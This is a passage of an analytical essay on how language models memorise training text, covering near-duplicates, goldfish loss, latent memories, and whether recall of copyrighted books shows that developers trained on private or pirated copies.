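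If strings with many exact copies also have many altered ones, earlier studies that used naturally occurring duplicates, including Carlini and colleagues' measurements of GPT-Neo, attribute some recall to exact copies that comes from near-duplicates. Exact counts could still correctly rank texts by how likely they are to be recalled. But the studies would underestimate the number of copies needed for recall, because they don't count the altered ones.

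Cooper and colleagues argue that researchers should treat near-duplicates as part of the training data. They count a sequence as present if the corpus contains another of the same length within a chosen edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Under a definition like this, many of the sequences Liu's team deleted would still have counted as present. Choosing the distance takes some judgement, because a looser limit also includes text that shares little more than a template.

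The Stanford AI Lab reports that Pythia-sized models continue the opening of the first Harry Potter book with "perfectly normal, thank you very much", even when the prompt calls the family Weasley and changes some of the other words. The meaning of the opening therefore seems to be part of what triggers the line. Altered copies usually preserve that meaning, which may be why they help.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

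*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides recalled text into three categories. It uses a public list of every sequence in Pythia's training data for which the model, given 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly.

Recitation covers sequences with more than five duplicates in the corpus, such as software licences, Bible verses and website boilerplate. Reconstruction covers rarer sequences that repeat or count upwards, such as a run of consecutive section numbers. Recollection covers the rest. The table gives the number of sequences in each category for the smallest and largest models, with percentages calculated from those numbers.

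| Category | Pythia 70M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 362,550 (88.1%) | 1,566,369 (83.7%) |
| Reconstruction | 30,430 (7.4%) | 55,114 (2.9%) |
| Recollection | 18,468 (4.5%) | 249,733 (13.3%) |

For the 12B model, the paper reports percentages of 84.6%, 4.1% and 11.3%, which don't match its counts. On either set of figures, most recalled sequences have many copies. But as model size increased, recollection grew more than thirteenfold while recitation grew about fourfold, so exact copy counts miss more of what larger models can recall.

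A text classed as recollection wasn't necessarily memorised from a few exposures. The examples include court opinions and a Bible passage that has four exact copies but probably occurs many more times in other translations. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model learns the small differences between such versions. Their test for templates recognises only repeating and counting patterns, so more complicated templates are also classed as recollection.

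The team chose the threshold of five using perplexity, which rises with loss. Perplexity best separated recalled from unrecalled sequences at six duplicates, and it barely separated them when sequences were heavily duplicated. Thresholds of one and ten generally did not improve predictions.

The researchers combined the number of exact duplicates with several other features to predict which sequences the 12B model would recall. They counted passages with a similar meaning and how many of these also had similar wording. They also recorded how common the tokens were, whether the text followed a simple template, how well it compressed, and the model's perplexity on the prompt and on the continuation.

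They compared a single statistical model using all these features with two sets of three models. One set had a separate model for each category, and the other divided the sequences at whatever feature values worked best. The three categories gave the most accurate predictions overall, though many of the sequences predicted to be recollections were not. None of the models used copy counts alone, so the study doesn't show how much the other features improve the predictions.

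Such a gain would be hard to interpret anyway, because a model's perplexity on a continuation almost directly measures whether the model can recite it. Extra copies lower perplexity, so including perplexity as a predictor can hide their effect. This may be why the researchers found that additional duplicates hardly mattered once a sequence had more than five. They also describe rescaling the features but not taking logarithms. If they used raw counts, a straight-line model would poorly fit an effect that grows with each doubling. Carlini and colleagues and the Hubble team both found that recall kept rising well beyond five copies.

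### What one document adds

A different way to deal with predictable text is to ask how much a model's performance depends on one particular document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) proposed this measure in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For a document x, it is

counterfactual memorisation = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x.

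Accuracy here is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly given all the preceding ones. To estimate it, the team trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million news articles. About 100 models trained on any given article and about 300 did not, so the team could use the same models to score every article.

Predictable text scores low because models do well on it whether or not they have trained on it. Text with many copies also scores low, because a model trained without one copy has probably trained on another. If an article has one near-duplicate in the collection, a model trained without the article still has a 25% chance of having trained on the near-duplicate. With ten near-duplicates, the chance of having trained on at least one is 94%. The average for models trained without the article therefore rises towards the average for models trained with it,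 and the difference shrinks.

Counterfactual memorisation measures the effect of removing one document from the training data while its copies remain. Among about 38,000 articles with near-duplicates, its correlation with the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Two nearly identical articles about new share options scored only 0.036, while an old news report in capital letters scored 0.65. The negative correlation doesn't mean that repetition reduces recall, because removing one of a hundred copies has little effect on the model. To learn whether copies explain recall, researchers have to remove them all, including the altered ones.

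*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to computer code. OLMo 3 32B reproduced 1.6% of the Python functions in one training collection almost exactly, but a comparison model that had not trained on that collection reproduced 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were reproduced by OLMo and not by the comparison model. Without the comparison, most of the apparent recall would have looked like an effect of training on the collection. The comparison model may have trained on nearly identical code from another source, or the functions it reproduced may have been standard code that is easy to predict.

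### Apertus and 128 planted copies

Apertus is a pair of open Swiss models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developers planted passages from Project Gutenberg books in the training data between 1 and 128 times (*Apertus*, 2025). They then gave the finished models up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original.

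They scored the output with Rouge-L, which finds the longest sequence of tokens that the output and the original share in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the original's. Unrelated prose scores above zero because it shares common words. With 500-token prompts, the 70B model averaged 0.178 on passages it had not trained on and 0.188 on passages with 128 copies in its training data. The most probable continuations often repeated themselves, which could have hidden some recall, so the team also sampled less repetitive ones. The two averages were still close, at 0.175 and 0.180.

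The developers credit a training method called goldfish loss. It leaves some tokens out of the usual loss:

loss = −(1/number of included tokens) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before it), summed over the included tokens only.

The training program for Apertus didn't train the model to predict about 2% of tokens, though the model still used them as context for later ones. The program chose these tokens by a fixed calculation on the 50 preceding tokens, so it skipped the same ones in every exact copy of a passage. Additional copies therefore didn't train the model to predict them. When the model later generates the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess can lead it away from the original.

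Experiments comparing the two kinds of training support this explanation. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), which introduced the method, a model memorised 84 of 100 articles under conditions designed to force memorisation, but none when a quarter of the tokens were left out. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) used the same 2% rate as Apertus. After 128 exposures, a normally trained 8B model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4.

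Goldfish loss may not be the whole explanation for Apertus, though. At a 2% rate, gaps are about 50 tokens apart. A model that had memorised everything except the gaps should often reproduce runs of that length, but the longest matching run after 128 copies averaged only about six tokens. The size of the corpus may also have prevented memorisation. If the effect of a copy shrinks in proportion to corpus size, 128 copies among 15 trillion tokens are equivalent to about four in Hubble's larger corpus, where an 8B model showed almost no memorisation of book passages copied four times. The last planted passages also came before the final 3 trillion tokens, so the models may have forgotten them. The developers didn't train a version of Apertus with normal loss, so they couldn't separate these effects.

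Goldfish loss did fail on some well-known texts. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 had a Rouge-L score of at least 0.7, and all came from canonical works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works occur many times on the web, often with different line breaks or spacing. A small difference in the preceding tokens changes which tokens the program leaves out, so the model can learn from one version what is missing in another. The damaged texts that Liu and colleagues used had the same effect, and Liu and colleagues present their result as a counterexample to goldfish loss. But canonical works also have far more copies than the other passages, so the number of copies alone could explain the recall.

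### Memories that ordinary prompts miss

Sometimes a model has memorised a duplicated text but the test fails to detect it. An extraction test that requires an exact match counts a continuation with one wrong token as a complete failure. Eichin and colleagues question whether such a strict test gives a robust definition of memorisation.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, used a less strict measure of recall. They prompted Pythia 1B with 32 tokens of a passage and counted the changes needed to turn the 64 tokens it generated next into the original text. They chose passages that seemed to occur only once, early in training, and that didn't compress well. As training continued, the model's output moved closer to the original at some points and further away at others, but recall didn't decline overall. The model came close to reciting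 some passages that it had apparently failed to memorise earlier. Adding random noise to its parameters could also restore recall. The researchers concluded that the memories had been present but hidden.

Near-duplicates could explain at least some of these failures. The team counted a repetition only if it shared a run of at least 30 tokens with the passage, so the count could have missed more heavily altered copies. Their examples include an automatic reply from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system and a blog disclaimer. At one stage, the model's version of the Ubuntu reply included a command, absent from the original, for joining a Spanish-language channel. The model had probably learned this command from another version of the reply.

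Attempts to remove memorised text provide clearer evidence that models can retain text they fail to recite. Huang and colleagues applied three removal methods to 90 sequences that a model could recite, then varied the prompts. The new prompts recovered 10 to 15 more tokens than the original ones. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a model no longer continued Shakespeare's first sonnet correctly from its opening lines. When the prompt included two more lines and part of a third, the model finished that line and recited the next.

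## What can hit counts reveal about secret training data?

Researchers use hit counts in two ways to study models whose training data is secret. First, they expect a model to recall texts that have many hits, which helps them choose material for testing it. Second, if a model recites a passage that no web search can find, they infer that its developer may have trained it on a private copy of the book. This second inference is weaker than it appears from its most striking figures.

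### Choosing books to test a model on

Chang and colleagues offered hit counts as a rough diagnostic because a model's familiarity with a book can distort tests of its other abilities. They demonstrated the problem by asking models to estimate each novel's year of publication from a random 250-word passage. ChatGPT's average error was 3.3 years for the tenth of books on which GPT-4 had the highest name cloze scores, and 29.8 years for the lowest-scoring tenth. ChatGPT also declined to answer more often for the lowest-scoring tenth (9% of books, compared with 4%).

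ChatGPT's error of 29.8 years is about what a model could achieve without reading the passage. If the least-recalled books were spread evenly between 1924 and 2020, always answering 1972 would give an average error of 24 years. The 95% interval for ChatGPT's error runs from 20 to 41 years, so it may have had a little skill. But a scholar who tested ChatGPT only on famous novels would have believed it could date unfamiliar prose to within a few years.

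Chang and colleagues suggest that a model asked to date a passage may recognise it as *Pride and Prejudice* and recall the year, which it could have learned from an encyclopedia. ChatGPT probably didn't work out the dates of famous books from their language. The researchers' other test was to estimate how much time passes within a passage. That answer can't be looked up, and the results were inconclusive. The clearest risk is therefore in tasks whose answer is a known fact about the book, such as its date, genre or author.

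Researchers choosing books for a test don't need to know whether OpenAI trained on the book itself, since familiarity from any source can spoil the test. They could avoid familiar books by, for example, discarding the half with the most Google hits. How well this works depends on the correlation between hits and recall. With GPT-4's correlation of 0.74 for older novels, and assuming hits and recall are jointly normal after rescaling, only about 3% of the best-recalled tenth would remain in the test. With the correlation of 0.37 for newer novels, about 24% would remain. A low hit count is therefore a reasonable safeguard for classics but a poor one for modern fiction, where running a name cloze test first would be safer.

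### Recalled passages that a web search missed

The best evidence for the reverse argument comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), a separate team from the two Liu teams cited earlier. They studied recall of 81 copyrighted books by 47 contemporary authors in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The longest recalled passages exceeded 460 consecutive words.

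The researchers took the 50 longest distinct passages from each book and used infini-gram to search for them in two web corpora. One was DCLM-Baseline, a 3.71-trillion-token corpus used to train OLMo-2. The other was 4.51 trillion tokens from OLMo 3's training data.

| Passages | Type of search | Missing from both corpora |
|---|---|---|
| All | Exact | About 61% |
| Over 150 words | Exact | About 90% |
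| Over 150 words | Ignoring capitals and punctuation | About 13% |

They also found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection. They concluded there was "strong circumstantial evidence" that some of the models had been trained on complete pirated copies, but acknowledged that the two corpora don't cover the whole web.

The 90% figure is weak evidence of a private source because exact searches for long passages usually fail anyway, as Nik Khah found with 140-word paragraphs from classic novels. Suppose a web copy differs from the printed edition in formatting at one word in every hundred. A ten-word string would match that copy about 90% of the time, but a 150-word string only 22%.

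The more forgiving search found roughly 87% of the long passages that the exact search had missed, which confirms that formatting was the main problem. Each of these passages has more than 150 consecutive words from a copyrighted book. Because they were in public web corpora, a model could have learned them without any private copy. The argument for private copies therefore depends mainly on the other 13%.

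### Why the other passages might be missing

OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek did not necessarily train on the pages that the team searched. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM-Baseline, describes the dataset's unfiltered pool as all of Common Crawl from before 2023, about 240 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline is 1.5% of that size. Much of the discarded text was repetitive or low-quality, but another developer would have selected different pages, and might have collected some that Common Crawl never visited.

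Filtering is especially likely to remove full copies of novels that sit on a single web page. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), simple rules removed 76% of the web documents in that model's initial pool, and one of the rules targets very long documents. The developers took these rules from the DCLM project, so the Olmo 3 and DCLM corpora probably have the same gap. The two corpora also overlap because both come from Common Crawl, so the second search is less informative than its size suggests.

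A random loss of pages would be a poor explanation for finding no copies of a passage that a model can recite. If the searched corpora included a random fifth of the web pages that a company trained on, a search would miss a passage that was on ten of those pages 11% of the time, but would miss one on fifty pages only about once in 70,000 times. Controlled experiments suggest that models usually need many copies to recite a long passage, so a random loss should have left some copies. A length filter, however, can remove every full copy of a novel because they are all too long, and leave only pages that quote a few sentences.

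Small differences in wording could also explain the missing passages. A search that ignores capitals and punctuation still misses a passage with a scanning error or a British spelling. If a web copy differed from the team's edition by one word in a thousand, 14% of 150-word passages would contain a difference, close to the share that was missing. But the models reproduced the wording of the team's edition, so a web copy with a different word in the middle of a passage is unlikely to be the only source. A model might still have combined several copies with errors in different places, as models did in the earlier experiments with deliberately damaged texts.

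### Could excerpts produce hundreds of words?

Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained only on scattered online excerpts should not reproduce hundreds of consecutive words. Their argument is convincing when the excerpts are short quotations. In the experiments described earlier, training on isolated 25-token pieces mostly failed to produce recall, and OLMo's apparent recall from excerpts of *The Silmarillion* involved only single names.

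A comparison in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave models up to 800 tokens of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates that is in Books3, and measured each model's chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on Books3, while Microsoft had not trained its model Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books.

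Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of Coates's book. Phi 4 could complete passages in only four small areas, all widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Model size can't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B, which is smaller than Phi 4, recalled some of Coates's own text. But the models' training differed in other ways too, and the web may contain much longer stretches of more popular books.

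The forgiving search found most of the passages over 150 words, so long stretches of copyrighted books do exist online. The argument about scattered excerpts makes short quotations an unlikely source, but it doesn't rule out unauthorised full copies on ordinary websites.

A single private copy would also not fully explain verbatim recall, because models rarely learn to recite a long passage from one exposure. A developer might train on its book collection several times, or the collection might contain several editions. Web copies could add to the effect of a private copy.

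The models tended to recall more of popular books, which suggests that something besides one copy per book was involved. Liu and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.704 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and the share of its words that the models recalled. With 81 books, the 95% interval is roughly 0.57 to 0.80. If every book had appeared once in a private collection and nowhere else, popularity should have mattered much less.

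The researchers take the correlation as confirmation that exposure on the web contributes to recall, but popular books may also have more editions in private collections. The recall measure also counts every matching run of five or more words, and 77% to 90% of the recalled words, depending on the experiment, were in runs of five to nine. The correlation therefore mostly concerns much shorter stretches of text than the passages in the web search.

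### What the pirated collections add

Finding 80 of 81 books in pirated collections is limited evidence that a model was trained on those collections. Books3 alone has almost 200,000 books, and the team had chosen many prize-winning and bestselling authors, whose books are likely to be in such collections whether or not a model recalls them. The evidence would be stronger if the model recalled books missing from the collections less well than equally popular books in them. With only one missing book, the team couldn't make that comparison.

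Gemini often stopped before reciting a passage and returned a notice naming the book, such as *The Kite Runner* or *Sapiens*. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these works. Google must have some way of recognising the text, but it could keep copies for that purpose without training Gemini on them.

The three models also recalled the same books to similar degrees, with correlations of at least 0.90 between each pair. Liu and colleagues reasonably attribute this to overlapping training data, but the correlations don't show whether the shared text came from web pages, pirated collections or both.

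Private sources can include purchased books as well as pirated files. Liu and colleagues note that Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books to train Claude. A web search would return nothing for a passage that was available only in such scans or only in a pirated file.

Private copies remain a plausible explanation for some of the missing passages, particularly since several developers are known to have trained on Books3. But the web search alone can't show which passages came from private copies.

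### Was a particular book in the training data?

Low recall doesn't show that a book was absent. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* gives results for three models whose training data included Books3, and for two novels in that collection, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books. The table shows how much of each novel was in 50-token passages that each model had at least a 1% chance of completing exactly.

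| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Someone who took recall below 1% as proof that a text was absent from the training data would be wrong in four of these six cases. Adding hit counts wouldn't solve the problem. Pythia recalled almost none of *Harry Potter*, even though the book was in its training data and has thousands of Google hits.

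High recall is better evidence, but it doesn't establish that the developer used the book itself. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain that a convincing proof has to show that the model would rarely behave the same way if its developer had left the text out. Nobody outside the company can check this directly, because they would have to train the model again without the text. A low loss is not proof of membership for the same reason.

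To illustrate the difficulty, they imagine a developer who deletes every excerpt of the Harry Potter novels but keeps the Wikipedia pages, reviews and fan sites. A model trained on the remaining text would still assign a higher probability to the novels' text than to a version in which the hero is called Leo Osborne, because it had learned about Harry Potter from the other pages.

Long verbatim recall is sounder evidence because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by luck. Zhang, Das and colleagues give an approximate upper limit:

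false positive rate ≲ (number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible continuations)

This assumes that the plausible continuations are about equally likely. "1 2 3 4" has one obvious continuation, so a model that recites it hasn't necessarily trained on that text. But the opening of a news report has so many possible 50-token continuations that an exact match almost certainly means the model trained on that wording.

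But the recalled wording could have come from the novel, a long quotation or an unauthorised web page. Zhang and colleagues, who tested open models on the 2023 passages, concluded that a high score can't show that a developer used a novel's full text unless the training corpus is public. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) similarly claims only that the recalled passages were in the training data, except in a few cases where it reports whole books.

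A chatbot's answer may match text on the web because the system fetched the page while answering, not because the model memorized it. This possibility matters in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice about Gemini and a publisher's news articles. The articles were available on the web, but Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on them. Szpunar did presume that the chatbot had used the articles to answer users' questions.

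### What disclosure would change

If a developer published the full training data, researchers could look for the book instead of inferring its presence. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's answer and the model's complete training data, including data from later training stages, and shows the documents that contain them. For a recited passage, a researcher could see whether the matches were in a full novel, a review or both, and get a true copy count. Researchers would still need experiments to work out which documents had caused the recall, and an exact search could miss near-duplicates.

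The European Union requires much less. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must list all large public datasets and describe private ones. For scraped text, it must name the crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of domains, though small companies can list fewer. The required detail varies by source to protect trade secrets.

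If such a summary listed Books3, anyone could check whether a novel was in that collection. If it listed archive.org, the site that supplied the most matches for copyrighted novels in 2023, researchers would know that the developer had scraped a likely source of book text. But they couldn't tell from a general description of a private collection whether it contained *Sandman Slim*, or from a list of domains how many copies of the novel remained after filtering and deduplication.

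Companies were also slow to publish these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by January 12, 2026, none from a major developer. The EU could not begin enforcing the rule until August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. In October 2026, more than 150 book publishers called on the EU to make developers disclose the works they train on, according to The Village Україна's *Понад 150 видавців вимагають від ЄС зобов'язати розробників ШІ розкривати дані* (2026).

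Publishers can gather some evidence without waiting for developers to disclose their training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest adding a random string, hidden from readers, to a text before publication. The publisher later checks whether a model assigns that string a higher probability than unused alternatives. If the publisher picked the string at random from 1,000 candidates, it would rank first by luck only once in 1,000 times. A publisher could also put different strings in an online excerpt and an e-book to find out which version a developer had used. This method can't help with books already in circulation, and a string that a model encounters only once may leave no detectable trace.
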